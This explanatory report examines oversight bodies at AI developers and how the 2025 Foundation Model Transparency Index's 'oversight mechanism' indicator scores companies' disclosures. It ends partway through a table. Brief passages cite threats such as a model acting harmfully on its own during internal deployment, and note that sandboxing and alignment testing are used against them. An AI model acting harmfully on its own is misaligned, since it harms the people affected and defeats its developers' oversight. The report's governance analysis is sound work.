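# Internal oversight bodies at AI developers: what transparency indices and disclosure rules ask for, and how to judge the answers

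## What an oversight body is and who asks about it

An oversight body is a standing group or office, inside or outside an AI developer, that reviews decisions about the company's models. It may be a committee of the board of directors, a panel of senior staff who meet before each launch, a chief risk officer, or a few outside academics. These models are mostly foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and many people adapt to their own uses. Laws, voluntary codes and published scorecards now ask developers how they govern decisions about these models. The answers are hard to judge without knowing roughly how a model is made and who has a say in it.

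### How a model gets from plan to release

Before training a model, executives and research leads decide how much computing power to use, which data to gather and what behaviour the training should reward. In early training, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Later stages shape how it behaves, often through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's outputs and the training pushes it toward higher scores. Engineers test intermediate versions during training. Before release, a separate team may run its own tests, using prompts that the builders have not seen. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this practice.

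By then the model may already be in use inside the company. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff or systems use the model, often before any customer does. "Deployment" alone means making the model available to outside users. A developer can do this through an interface to its own servers, which lets it restrict who uses the model and how, or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review of the decision to publish them is of little use unless it happens before publication.

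Formal authority runs from the board through the executives to the research leads, but people well below the board make many of the choices that determine what a model will be like. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its safety framework, meaning its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. In the April 2025 version, which shows one way to make final decisions, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

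Release used to be the natural time to review a model, but review is moving earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models stay in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, the company monitors them closely and tests their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.

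The shift makes sense because a committee that meets only before launch comes too late for harms that occur while a model is still internal. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists several: staff may misuse the model, thieves may steal it, or it may act harmfully on its own.

### The kinds of oversight body

The bodies below are listed roughly from the top of a company down, with outsiders last. The limits are typical, and a charter or contract can change most of them.

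| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Set strategy, overrule or replace executives | Watch daily work; outside directors serve part-time and depend on what executives tell them |
| Board committee | Give one subject, such as safety, more time than the full board has | Go beyond the authority that the board lends it |
| Management committee | Review a launch quickly, with people who know the model | Easily hold out against the executives it answers to |
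| Named officer, such as a chief risk officer | Answer personally for risk and report on it to the board | Claim independence from management |
| Review team | Run tests and examine the evidence in detail | Settle the outcome, unless someone gives it that authority |
| Internal audit | Check whether controls work and tell the board directly | Take or veto the release decision |
| Outside advisory panel | Criticise without fear for a job at the company | See what the company withholds, or bind it without a contract |

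The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors is a standard way to combine several of these in corporate governance. The teams that build and sell the product are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff support and challenge those teams. Internal audit is independent of both groups and reports to the board. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

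Many writers on AI use "internal audit" for any audit that a company's own staff carry out. In the corporate sense, it means a unit that is independent of the teams it checks, tests whether controls work, and reports to the board. An engineering group that evaluates its own company's model is not internal audit in this sense.

When Schuett last revised the article, in 2024, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. Schuett relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have such structures under other names. Part of the finding is now out of date, because OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee.

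### Three activities that share a name

"Oversight" is used in three senses. For an oversight body, it means overseeing a company's decisions, as when a board reviews a plan to train or release a model.

Human oversight of a running AI system means that a person monitors the system and can correct it, like a loan officer who can reverse an automated refusal. The playbook to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describes "appeal and override" processes that let people flag incidents in real time and rule on a system's outputs. It also covers organizational oversight, warning that unclear responsibilities and chains of command weaken risk management. A well-run company has both kinds, but a developer doesn't answer a question about its governance by explaining that moderators check flagged conversations.

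Government oversight is carried out by a public authority with legal powers. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of aviation regulators, who may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. An internal committee has no such powers over its employer, but a regulator is seldom present when a company chooses a launch date.

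OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure environment on its premises. These outside assessors' findings could be valuable to a board or a safety committee, but supplying evidence about models is a separate job from reviewing the company's decisions about them.

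### Four questions to put to any such body

1. Existence: does the company have a body that reviews decisions about its models?
2. Disclosure: has the company told the public about it?
3. Scope: which matters does the body review, and at what stage?
4. Blocking power: can it stop or delay a decision, or can it only advise?

An oversight body can do well on some of these questions and poorly on others. Meta's Oversight Board exists, Meta has published its bylaws, and its rulings bind the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes it as the only ethics board with binding power. But the board rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, so anyone who checked its existence, disclosure and blocking power but not its scope would wrongly conclude that it is a strong check on Meta's AI models. Microsoft's Aether committee did focus on AI, but its role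 was to advise the company's leadership.

An oversight body's scope in practice can also differ from its scope on paper, and a body with the power to block decisions can't use it on those it never hears about. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board for AI and policing technologies. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

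A company that publishes nothing about an oversight body may not have one, or may have an active one that it has never described. An outside reader can fairly record the failure to disclose, but has weaker grounds for concluding that no internal review takes place.

### Why outsiders ask

Outsiders can answer very little of this. They do not normally see a safety committee's minutes, the test results it considered, or a list of the launches it did not review. Kolt and colleagues describe a similar information gap between government and industry, and give the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which left out foundation models.

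The company gains from releasing a model because training is expensive, rivals are close behind, and revenue comes only once customers can use it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a sign of commercial pressure. The money involved has grown since then. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), seven established AI companies made up more than 35% of the S&P 500.

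Schuett describes how that pressure can affect a safety review. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause would cost the company a great deal, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. Without lying, they may treat the review as a formality or read an ambiguous test result generously. They also have a reason to be strict, since a disastrous launch would be expensive, but that cost is uncertain and comes later than the immediate cost of delay.

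Directors, like outsiders, can lack information about a company. They may have full legal authority over it but not the facts they need to use that authority, so an outsider learns little from being told only that "the board oversees safety." In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett treats those reports with caution and doubts that anyone can say what an internal audit function would have changed.

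### What researchers proposed

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described options for companies building an ethics board, which they defined as a collective body that promotes ethical behaviour in an organisation. The options covered the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources. Possible responsibilities included overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments, advising the directors and protecting whistleblowers.

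Much of their analysis concerns a tradeoff between a board's power and its knowledge of the company. A company can set up an external board as a separate legal entity and agree by contract to follow its decisions, though the analysis predicts that few companies would sign such a contract. An external board's members are more independent, but they must wait for the company to share information. An internal board gets more information and understands the culture better, but management can disband it at any time, and its members have to consider their own careers.

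Even under a binding contract, the board cannot physically hold back a model, and the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores the board is liability for breach. Members can still put pressure on the company by publishing their objections or resigning, and employees can threaten to leave, which is a serious matter for a company short of talent.

An oversight body's effectiveness depends heavily on practical details such as how often it meets and how it is funded. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models are released roughly every 110 days, or more than three a year. A board on Axon's schedule could comment on strategy, but it could not examine each release without extra meetings. A company that pays its board directly can also use the payments as leverage. Meta addressed this by funding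 a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the Oversight Board.

The strongest reservation, from the same paper, is that most ethics boards duplicate or supplement work that another part of the company should already do. The paper defends this duplication as an extra layer of defence where the stakes are high, but acknowledges that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch mistakes.

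Schuett argues for internal audit on the premise that directors lack information. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to learn whether a company follows its safety framework. They could question how it chose which dangers to test for, and give worried employees someone to approach outside the chain of command. Schuett also warns that audits could slow work down, that senior management could capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether particular people can spot a bad practice.

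Two years later, Gomez and colleagues discussed how to design such a function. They separate audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance. Governance audits cover the oversight bodies, checking whether board oversight, safety committees, release gates and procedures for overriding a decision work as described. They judge that a model audit gives the most direct evidence of danger but costs the most and becomes outdated fastest, as new ways around the safeguards appear, while a governance audit costs least and stays valid longest. This ranking is based on general audit practice and argument, and has not been tested at an AI company. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that anyone provides assurance about governance, which seems odd given the ranking, since developers already pay outsiders to test their models.

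Kolt and colleagues consider disclosure from the recipient's side. They propose that developers report on development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Mitigations include review processes and other internal governance mechanisms, as well as cases where those procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. Reporting such cases is unusually demanding, because developers would have to show how oversight worked in practice as well as describe how it should work.

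### Indices and disclosure rules

A transparency index is a published set of scores for what companies disclose, judged against fixed criteria. Each scored question is called an indicator and has notes on what earns the point. The main index for this report is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities has run since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 the year before, but only 9 indicators carried over unchanged, so part of that fall may reflect a harder test. One of the new edition's accountability indicators, "oversight mechanism", concerns a body that reviews core issues before deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a different kind of scorecard, the AI Safety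 Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices.

Wan and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Kolt and colleagues as a motive for the accountability indicators, but the two projects serve different readers. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about internal governance with governments, independent experts and other developers that also contribute information. An index depends on what a company will disclose publicly. A developer might reasonably give a regulator an account of a failed review that it would never post on its website, so a company that discloses little publicly may still disclose more in private.

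A disclosure rule is a law, code or reporting framework that calls for a developer to publish or report how it operates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of the most capable models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is tied to the AI Act, and companies can choose whether to sign it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are pledges that 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in its Hiroshima process.

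Companies have begun to write documents in response to such rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with the California act and the EU code. The framework says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development and after deployment. The word "may" matters when judging this disclosure, because the sentence permits a review at every stage from training onward but does not by itself commit the company to any.

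## Reading the Foundation Model Transparency Index's oversight question

Only one of the 100 indicators in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, number 98 ("oversight mechanism"), covers oversight bodies. A company gets one point for it or none. Wan and colleagues explain that each indicator has a name, a one-line definition, notes on what satisfies it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure, but their paper lists only the names and definitions. Anyone who relies on the paper's list alone will misjudge this indicator, because the notes add a second way to earn the point that is not apparent from the definition.

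Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the notes in the company reports that accompany the index. Each entry contains the question, the company's answer, the scorers' brief reason for the score, and then the notes and example. In IBM's report, the words "Not disclosed" appear directly under answers that earned the point, which can mislead a new reader. The words seem to belong to a separate field for supporting documents. In OpenAI's report, that field contains quotations from the company's publications.

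### The text of the indicator

The definition concerns whether the developer has "an internal or external body that reviews core issues regarding the model" before deployment. The notes are three sentences long:

- The developer gets the point if it discloses that it has such a body and gives "some description of its scope". It also gets the point if it discloses that it has no such body.
- An oversight mechanism goes "beyond mere external risk evaluation". The question is whether "a formal body regularly reviews design and deployment decisions".
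- Model objectives, data usage and risk mitigation are examples of what core issues "may include".

The example answer comes from an imaginary developer whose advisory board of ethicists, academics and people from civil society meets monthly to review training processes and look for new risks. The board's recommendations about deployment "are not binding".

### What a body needs to qualify

The index's explanation of the question calls for an oversight body that is both formal and standing. "Formal" excludes colleagues who look over each other's work, and "regularly" excludes a meeting called for a single launch. But the sentence on awarding the point mentions only a body and some description of its scope, and the scorers have tended to apply that easier test. In its report on Anthropic, Stanford CRFM justifies the score by saying that a trust and a single staff member "suffice as oversight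 mechanisms". One person is not a body in the everyday sense, though this one holds a permanent post, reviews assessments of the company's models and safeguards, and reports to the board every quarter.

The notes set no minimum number of meetings. The imaginary board meets monthly, but the AI company Writer earned the point with an internal compliance committee that meets quarterly, according to Stanford CRFM. The notes also don't require the body to be independent, since internal and external bodies count equally.

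**Core issues.** "May include" makes the three matters (objectives, data and risk mitigation) examples, so a body doesn't have to cover all of them. In practice, one is enough. In the report from Stanford CRFM, OpenAI answered that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. That falls under risk mitigation, and the answer contained nothing on objectives or data.

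The notes do not define the three terms. "Model objectives" is also the name of a separate indicator, on the learning objectives of each training stage, so the natural reading is a review of what the training rewards. But it could also mean the company's purpose in building the model. "Data usage" might refer to training data or to what the company does with its users' conversations. A company that writes "our committee reviews data usage" repeats the index's phrase without saying which it means.

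The definition specifies only when oversight happens, which is before deployment. The notes add design decisions, and the imaginary board covers both, because it reviews training and makes recommendations about release. On a strict reading, a committee that first sees a model when it is finished falls short. The scorers have not been this strict. They gave the point to OpenAI, whose answer concerned test results and did not mention design, and to Writer, whose answer described a committee that reviews risks in the development process but did not mention release.

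The notes do not cover internal deployment. Wan and colleagues count it among the stages a model may pass through before general release, but a committee that meets a week before the public launch still reviews the model "prior to deployment" in the ordinary sense, even if staff have been using it for months. The indicator therefore leaves out an important part of the period a review should cover for a developer whose main risks arise before launch.

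A developer can earn the point even if its oversight body has no power to block decisions, because the index's example of a model answer is a board whose recommendations are non-binding.

### When "we have none" earns the point

A developer that plainly states it has no oversight body gets the same point as one that describes a powerful committee, because the index measures how much companies disclose, not how well they behave. Several other indicators work the same way. For example, the developer Writer earned the point for responsible-use documentation by acknowledging that it offers its model "as is" and provides no such documentation.

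A developer can earn a point on the index by reporting that it has nothing to disclose, but not by declining to disclose. IBM got no point for statistics on how often it enforces its acceptable use policy because it answered that it does not publish them. It would have earned the point if it had reported that it never enforces the policy. Amazon likewise got no point on whistleblower protection after answering that it had made no public disclosures about its policy.

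The rule has a sensible reason behind it, though it can produce strange results, as in IBM's case. If only companies with a committee could score, a company without one would have an incentive to present an existing meeting as an oversight body. Under the 2025 rule, it can admit that it has no committee without lowering its score, although the admission may still hurt it with customers or regulators.

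An outside reader can't tell from the score alone whether a company has an internal oversight body. A company can score 1 by answering that it has none, and a 0 means only that the scorers found no adequate answer.

### The indicators around it

"Oversight mechanism" is one of three accountability indicators at the end of the index, along with whistleblower protection and government commitments. Three earlier indicators are easy to confuse with it because they also concern how a company organises or controls a release.

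| Indicator | What the developer has to disclose | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | That a policy exists, what it protects, how the company handles reports, and any external oversight of the process; or that it has no policy | Whether anyone reviews models when nobody complains |
| Government commitments | A complete list of commitments to government bodies | Whether the company keeps them |
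| Organization chart | How the staff who develop and deploy the model are organised | Whether any of those teams reviews the others' decisions |
| Release stages | The steps of the release, such as an internal test, a closed beta and general availability | Who decides to move from one step to the next |
| Risk thresholds | Which harms the company scores, how it scores them, and what triggers a block, delay or change to a release; or that it uses no explicit thresholds | Who judges that the model has crossed a threshold |

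The oversight indicator has the least demanding notes of the three accountability indicators, requiring only "some description" from a company. By contrast, Amazon lost the point for government commitments because its list left out one set of pledges, those to the White House. Writer lost the whistleblower point because it described an anonymous reporting line but kept the details in its employee handbook.

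Companies also seem more willing to describe their release process than their internal structure. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies disclosed their release stages and seven disclosed risk thresholds, but only three (AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer) disclosed an organization chart.

The entry on risk thresholds is worth reading with the one on oversight. The threshold notes cover what would "block, delay, or otherwise modify a model's release", but not who makes that decision. This is the closest the index comes to a question about blocking power. The oversight notes cover who reviews the model, without covering what happens if the reviewers object. OpenAI said in both answers that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results. The scorers gave one point for the thresholds and the action they trigger, and the other for the group. To find out whether the group can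 stop a release, a reader has to combine the two answers and then check the company's safety framework.

The index also has separate indicators for the external parties that evaluated the model before deployment and for the parties that the developer hired to evaluate its risks. The phrase "beyond mere external risk evaluation" keeps the same work from counting again as oversight.

### Why the question arrived in 2025

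The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index had no question about internal oversight. The closest indicator, in a group on distribution, covered how developers made release decisions. The first edition, in October 2023, scored 10 companies on 100 indicators using public information. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. The second edition, in May 2024, used the same indicators, but companies submitted reports that could include previously unpublished information. Fourteen companies did so, and the average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85.

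The team rewrote most of the index for 2025, adding 55 new indicators and creating another 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. Some changes raised the standard, since earlier editions had given points for statements as empty as saying that a language model is capable of "text generation". Others were meant to shift attention from the models to the companies. Wan and colleagues argue that most measurement in AI concentrates on the technology, although the companies make the core decisions that shape it. So they added an indicator to each of the index's three domains: the organization chart to the domain on the resources that go into a model, the roadmap for future models to the domain on the model itself, and oversight to the domain on what happens downstream.

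The accountability group as a whole drew on AI developers' many voluntary commitments to governments, new laws protecting whistleblowers, and the proposal by Kolt and colleagues. The oversight indicator adopts only a small part of that proposal and does not cover failed reviews.

The index's shift towards assessing organisations partly answers an early criticism. EleutherAI, an AI research group that releases open models, objected that the first edition claimed to measure the transparency of foundation models but measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. An indicator about a company's committees does not claim to measure the model, so the first part of that objection does not apply to it. But the indicator still measures documentation, so a company that describes its committee well will outscore one that has a better committee but does not describe it.

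The indicator is new, so there are no comparable scores from 2023 or 2024, and the fall in the average to 41 is not evidence that companies became more secretive about oversight. There seems to be no 2026 edition as of early December 2026, so the 2025 wording is still current. A citation dated 2026 may refer to the 2025 edition, because Wan and colleagues published their paper on that edition in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The editions have come at irregular intervals, so it makes sense to check the indicator's number and notes again before relying on them.

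### From an answer to a score

The team contacted 23 companies in late April 2025, and seven (30%) agreed to write their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The year before, 74% had agreed, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Each company had four weeks, or up to six on request, to respond to all 100 indicators for its flagship model.

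The index team wrote the reports for six other companies that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Team members searched company websites, technical papers, code repositories and filings with regulators, while an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources. On average, for each company, the agent missed information that team members had found for eight indicators and found information that they had missed for 13. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the team checked everything by hand.

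The agent was most useful in the downstream domain, which includes the oversight indicator. It found extra information there on three to 14 indicators per company. Wan and colleagues suggest that facts about the earlier stages of development tend to be in a few long documents, while other information is scattered. A description of an oversight body could be in a safety framework, a blog post or a page on corporate governance. A search can easily miss it, in which case the company has to point it out.

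In July and August, two team members then independently scored each of the 13 companies on all 100 indicators, for a total of 1,300 scores each. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores, compared with about 85% in each of the earlier editions. They discussed the 138 disagreements until they reached a consensus on each, and wrote down a reason for the score.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Before the companies responded, the average score was about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. On that rough assumption, the scorers' agreement was three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect, which is respectable for a task that involves this much judgement. But agreement only shows consistency. If both scorers read "a formal body" generously, they will agree with each other and still depart from the notes. The figure also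 covers all the indicators together, so agreement could be lower on a loosely worded one.

Finally, the team sent reports and provisional scores to all 13 companies, including the six that had not taken part. Companies had a week for a first response, and many followed it with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The vast majority of the changes came from what the companies told the team, though a few came from the team applying its criteria more evenly.

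That gain is nearly a quarter of the final average, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into dealing with it, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A company may have written its answer about oversight for the scorers in the summer of 2025, and the same description may not appear in any policy that binds its staff, so it is worth searching the company's own documents for the body's name. The answers are also ageing. OpenAI's, for example, concerns o3, its flagship model as of May 2025.

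Two of the paper's lead authors have connections that may matter to readers. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, according to the paper. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, was one of the independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for these models.

### Scoring three invented answers

The three answers below are invented. The scores come from applying the notes as written.

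| Answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our Model Review Committee consists of the heads of research, security, legal and policy and meets every two weeks. It reviews training data and the results of risk tests, and no model goes on public release without its approval." | 1 | A standing body with a described scope that includes design and deployment |
| "Every model goes through rigorous internal review before release." | 0 | An activity, with no body and no scope |
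| "A panel of six outside academics meets twice a year to advise us on training plans and upcoming releases. Its advice is not binding." | 1 | An external body with a described scope; the notes do not require binding power |

If the company gave only the committee's name and membership, it would not earn the point, because the notes require some description of scope. Judging by OpenAI's answer, adding a clause such as "which reviews the results of risk tests" would probably be enough. Google's answer is closer to a full description. It names an internal council that gave feedback during development and later checked test results against the company's safety expectations, and Stanford CRFM records that it awarded the point because of this council.

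The second answer should score 0 because it identifies neither the reviewers nor the subject of the review. "Rigorous internal review" could describe a demanding committee or two engineers with a checklist. But Amazon earned the point with an answer that also named no committee. It referred to a commitment to make its safety framework part of a company-wide Responsible AI Governance Program. Stanford CRFM explains that the framework itself describes the oversight mechanism, so the scorers evidently considered the framework as well as the answer. The invented answer has no such document to support it, but with a link to a policy that described the review, it might well have scored 1. The company could also repair the answer after receiving its provisional score by naming the group that does the reviewing.

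The outside panel resembles the index's own example, except that it meets less often. Two meetings a year is regular, so the score doesn't change, although such a panel could not examine every release. Small changes to the panel's role would matter more than how often it meets. If the academics only tested the models for dangerous capabilities, the answer would describe external risk evaluation and should score 0. If they met the chief executive twice a year to discuss the future of AI, they would not be reviewing core issues regarding a model, and a strict scorer would refuse the point.

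A fourth company could write "We have no such body" and get a 1, the same score as the company whose committee can stop a release and the one whose panel can't. A fifth could write "We do not comment on internal governance" and get a 0, even if its committee were stricter than the others. Anyone using the index to compare these companies should record each answer beside its score.

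## What developers disclosed and how it was scored

Seven companies earned the point for an oversight mechanism in the 2025 index: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Writer. Meta, Mistral and xAI did not. An unofficial copy of the scores also gives Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney a 0, but anyone quoting those three results should first check indicator 98 in the company reports from Stanford CRFM (2025). The table summarizes the other ten companies' answers and the scorers' reasons.

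| Company | Body or arrangement | What it reviews | Scorers' reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Regular meetings with the OECD, two AI testing firms and some customers | Risks, with no further detail | The meetings are an external oversight mechanism | 1 |
| Amazon | A company-wide governance programme | Not stated in the answer | Amazon's safety framework describes the mechanism | 1 |
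| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust and Responsible Scaling Officer | Assessments of capabilities and safeguards | The trust and the officer are enough | 1 |
| Google | Responsibility and Safety Council, AGI Safety Council | Ethics and safety assessments, test results, response plans, use of the safety framework | The first council is an oversight mechanism | 1 |
| IBM | AI Ethics Board | Models' proposed features and capabilities | The board is the oversight mechanism | 1 |
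| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Results of tests for three kinds of dangerous capability | The group is enough | 1 |
| Writer | Quarterly compliance committee | Security, privacy and compliance risks, including those in model development | Writer disclosed an internal body | 1 |
| Meta | None given | None given | Meta does not disclose this | 0 |
| Mistral | None given | None given | No information | 0 |
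| xAI | None given | None given | Nothing specific on oversight in its draft risk framework | 0 |

A company can also earn this point by stating that it has no oversight body, but none of the seven did so. A score of 1 in 2025 therefore at least means that the scorers credited some kind of arrangement.

### IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM had the highest overall score in the index, 95 out of 100, and gave one of the fuller answers on oversight. Stanford CRFM reproduces that answer in the report on Granite, IBM's family of foundation models.

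IBM's AI Ethics Board is a group of leaders from across the company, distinct from its board of directors. It includes experts in AI research, law, policy, privacy and business operations. In its answer, IBM mentions no outside members and doesn't say how many people sit on the board, who appoints them, how often they meet or whom they report to.

IBM gives the board three missions: to offer guidance and "decision-making support" as the company develops, deploys and uses AI and other technologies; to keep that work consistent with the company's values; and to advance trustworthy AI for clients, partners and society. The third is closer to promotion than to review. Reviewing Granite is therefore one task within a much wider role, and IBM does not say how much of the board's time it takes.

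The board reviews the Granite models, including their proposed features and capabilities, and gives feedback before release so that the research and technical teams can act on it. The word "proposed" counts in IBM's favour, because a committee that sees a feature while it is still a proposal can change the design, which gives it more options than a committee that sees only finished test results.

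IBM does not claim that the board decides anything about a release. "Support" for decisions implies that somebody else makes them, and IBM does not say who does or what happens if a team ignores the board's feedback. It also gives no example of a Granite model that changed because of the board. The board may have more authority under IBM's internal rules, but on this evidence an outside reader should treat it as advisory.

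The timing of the review matters more for IBM than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because IBM publishes Granite's weights under a permissive licence and does not restrict how downloaded copies behave. IBM also says it does not coordinate with any government body on evaluating Granite. In its answer on detecting AI-generated text, it describes Granite as focused on small models for lower-risk uses. If that is right, an advisory review may be proportionate, but the same arrangement would be much less reassuring at a company that trains the most capable models.

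### Answers built on safety frameworks

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have a different starting point. Their answers all draw on safety frameworks, which deal mainly with dangerous capabilities.

Google's disclosure is the most detailed of the four. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments of the model's new capabilities and later test results. Google is the only one of the seven to mention an approval. If a model reaches an alert threshold for misuse, "appropriate internal corporate governance bodies such as" the council review and approve a response plan. The phrase "such as" allows Google to send the plan to a different body. A second group, the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, periodically reviews how the company is implementing its framework,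 rather than reviewing individual models.

OpenAI is the only company whose answer includes a finding. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company states that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This is useful evidence that the group met and did some work on these particular models, whereas IBM's and Writer's answers describe what their oversight bodies do in general. But OpenAI's answer covers only those three categories of risk, and a model can cause other kinds of harm.

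The index team compiled Anthropic's entry from the company's publications, and the choice of passages is odd. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, but the passage in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is mostly about what the trust does not do. Anthropic does not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It is unclear whether a model release counts as either, so the passage is weak evidence that the trust reviews models. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company carries out its safety framework, is a stronger basis for the point.

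Amazon's entry contains the least information. The single sentence in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* does not say what is reviewed, so readers must open the safety framework to learn what Amazon's oversight consists of.

### What the bodies are said to review

The indicator's notes give model objectives, data usage and risk mitigation as examples of core issues. None of the seven answers mentions data usage, and none mentions model objectives unless IBM's "features and capabilities" counts. Writer's answer comes closest to mentioning data usage. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer's committee considers privacy, security and compliance, and people from the privacy, legal, security and AI research teams attend. But a privacy review could be about customers' documents without covering the training data.

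Two answers cover mitigation on a strict reading of the term, and five do on a loose one. Anthropic's officer reviews assessments of safeguards and Google's council reviews response plans, both of which are clearly mitigation. AI21, OpenAI and Writer describe reviews of risk but don't mention what anyone does to reduce it. Amazon's is the only answer that doesn't say what is reviewed.

The disclosures probably concentrate on risk because the companies had already written about it. A developer with a safety framework has text ready about dangerous capabilities and who assesses them, but it may have nothing comparable about who approves a training dataset. Lawyers and privacy staff at a large company are still likely to look at training data, but the company may not think of them as an oversight body.

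The omission of data from OpenAI's oversight answer is still a gap, because outsiders know so little about the data from other sources. OpenAI earned a point on only one of the index's first 28 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and environmental impact. It earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Readers therefore can't examine OpenAI's training data directly, or tell from the oversight answer whether anyone inside the company does so on the public's behalf.

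### One point for IBM, one for AI21

AI21 Labs, which develops models for businesses, reported in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* that it regularly meets with the OECD, some of its customers, and two companies that test AI systems for weaknesses (Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI) to discuss risks. The scorers accepted these meetings as an external oversight mechanism.

| | IBM | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|---|
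| Who takes part | Company leaders from several fields | An intergovernmental organisation, two testing firms, some customers |
| Standing body | Yes | Not stated; the answer describes meetings |
| Subject | Proposed features and capabilities of Granite | Risks |
| Before release | Yes | Not stated |
| What follows | Feedback that teams can build into the model | Not stated |
| Score | 1 | 1 |

IBM's board can learn of a planned feature and ask the researchers to change it. Nothing in AI21's answer suggests that its partners see a model before release or comment on whether to release it, and the meetings may not include all the partners at once. Read literally, the notes require a formal body, so AI21 should have scored 0. The meetings may well be valuable, since a testing firm could find a weakness that a committee of executives would miss, but a company can hold them without giving anyone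 the job of reviewing its decisions.

AI21's answer on how it enforces its acceptable use policy matches the index's sample answer word for word. The oversight answers from AI21 and Writer both open with "We convene", as the sample for that indicator does. The companies seem to have consulted the samples while drafting. Their answers may still be true, but this is another reason to check whether the companies' own documents describe the same arrangement.

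In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD's voluntary reporting scheme, AI21 argues that it demonstrates accountability primarily through transparency and through engagement with customers, regulators and independent third parties. This fits the picture of a company that relies on outside contacts, but it is only a partial check because the evidence is partly circular. One of the third parties AI21 names is the Stanford team behind the index, so AI21 cites its dealings with the index as evidence of accountability while the index awards it points for accountability.

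### Beside the other accountability indicators

The same ten companies scored as follows on all three of the index's accountability indicators.

| Company | Oversight | Whistleblowers | Government commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 |
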